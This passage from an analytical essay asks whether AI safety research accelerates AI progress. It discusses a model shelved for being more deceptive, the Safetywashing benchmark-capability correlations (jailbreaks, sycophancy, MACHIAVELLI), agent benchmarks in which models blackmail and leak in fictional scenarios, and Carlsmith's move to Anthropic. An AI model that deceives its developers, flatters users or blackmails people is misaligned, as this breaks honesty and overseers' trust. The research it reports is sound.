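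Developers can also now detect some faults that used to be hidden. One LessWrong commenter expected commercial pressure to prevent embarrassments like the Bing chatbot, but not to motivate research on models that deceive their developers. OpenAI has since shelved a model partly because it was more deceptive. Fixing deception that tests detect now brings a release forward, so developers have a reason to do it, but they still have no such reason to fix deception that the tests miss.

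### Do safety scores just measure ability?

A researcher choosing a project might want to know whether a problem will go away as models improve. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to measure this in *Safetywashing*, their term for presenting ordinary progress in AI as progress in safety.

They first gave each model a single score for general ability. They took results from 12 standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, put them on a common scale, and found the weighted sum on which the models differed most. For 26 chat models, this score captured about 71% of the variation in results. For each safety benchmark, they then ranked the models by ability and by benchmark score, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 100% means that the rankings are identical, and a negative correlation means that more capable models tend to do worse on the safety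 benchmark.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with ability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long passages (used in research on supervising AI) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers of the kind people prefer | 78.7% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Refuses harmful requests despite tricks | −31.4% |
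| MACHIAVELLI | Behaves ethically in text adventures | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacks knowledge useful for bioweapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks largely tracked general ability and the computing power used in training. It was hard to guess which benchmarks these would be. For example, two measures of whether a model is appropriately confident sound almost the same, but their correlations with accuracy were 95.5% and 20.1%.

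These results are better evidence about whether safety work would have happened anyway than about whether it speeds up AI development. If more capable models are more truthful by this measure, developers will raise the score just by continuing to improve their models, and a safety researcher who raises it has mostly made the same progress happen sooner. Ren and colleagues advise researchers to move to problems that will persist as models grow.

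A safety project can still speed up AI development when its benchmark correlates weakly with general ability. Resistance to jailbreaks doesn't improve automatically as models become more able, but companies need some of it before they can release a chatbot, so progress on it may remove an obstacle to sales. A high correlation is also not a reason to reject a method that researchers test on a single model, because the model's ability then stays fixed. Ren and colleagues reply that people tend to drop that precaution once a benchmark becomes popular. They also left out interpretability, which had no well-established benchmark.

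Newer results on agents are more mixed. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. In one of them, R-Judge, models judge whether records of an agent's behaviour are safe. Scores averaged across safe and unsafe records correlated with general knowledge at 0.71, but scores for recognising the safe records correlated at only 0.16. The same benchmark can therefore appear to measure general ability or not, depending on how researchers score it.

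The correlations also depend on how many models are tested. The correlation of 0.16 was 0.85 when the researchers had tested only nine models. An apparent trade-off between R-Judge and a test of harmful tasks, with a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, vanished with 18. More knowledgeable models were also worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, with a correlation of −0.44 across 21 models, but this link weakened in a larger group. Ren and colleagues used more models than these early samples, but not many more than Wang and colleagues eventually tested, so their "around half" should carry a wide margin of error.

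*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of how agents fail, finds that safety and capability have improved only partly together. Training aimed at safe behaviour reduced agents' vulnerability by substantially more than would be expected from general progress. This is a reason to think additional safety work can achieve something that general progress wouldn't, at least if developers wouldn't have done the same training anyway.

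### Joining a developer despite the race

In November 2025 Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic to help write the document that describes how Claude should behave. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he explains his decision and concedes an unusual amount. He puts the chance that technology like Anthropic's destroys humanity's future in double digits. He doesn't think any company has an adequate plan for superintelligence, and says that a wiser and better coordinated world wouldn't let any of them build it.

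He joined because he thought it might be the best way for him to help. The work suited his background in philosophy, and he wanted to see firsthand the pressures he had written about. He also thinks Anthropic does more good than harm in expectation. A leading developer can study dangerous behaviour in the most advanced models, share what it finds and support regulation with unusual credibility. In his view, these benefits outweigh Anthropic's "marginal role" in worsening the race and bringing powerful AI closer.

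He doesn't estimate that role in months. His main check is to imagine the industry without Anthropic, which he thinks would be worse, but he notes the comparison should include what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead. Anthropic has hired so many safety researchers and other safety staff that they might have been more useful spread across governments, charities and other companies. He accepts that Anthropic's researchers have sped AI up, citing Amodei's work on the early GPT models, but he also thinks parts of the safety community have been too careful to avoid speeding it up.

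Carlsmith doesn't think that whether Anthropic is good for the world settles whether someone should work there. As a first approximation, a new employee can expect to strengthen whatever the company is already doing, but a particular job may have a different effect. He knows people at organisations he considers more harmful than Anthropic who, he thinks, are right to be there. Ngo distrusts this kind of marginal reasoning. Carlsmith mentions that one person's choice to take such a job may be linked to other people's, but he doesn't work out what follows. He says more about a related argument, that Anthropic should shut down because it would want every developer to do the same. He answers that some developers say they will continue whatever anyone else does, so Anthropic's choice isn't linked to theirs.

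The choices of safety-motivated people considering joining Anthropic are much more likely to be linked. If a hundred of them reason as Carlsmith did, we should consider what a hundred capable people together add to a leading developer. Carlsmith says he is mostly "biting the bullet" on that concentration of talent.

Carlsmith's own effect on the pace is probably very small. A document about Claude's character won't make the model much better at research, though a more pleasant and dependable Claude may sell better. Anthropic would also have found someone else to write it. The other work he gave up may matter more. A commenter on his post thought he could have been highly effective as a lobbyist or diplomat working for an international treaty on superintelligence. Carlsmith says that most of his doubt is about whether he could do more valuable work elsewhere, and that this is the most likely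 reason he would leave.
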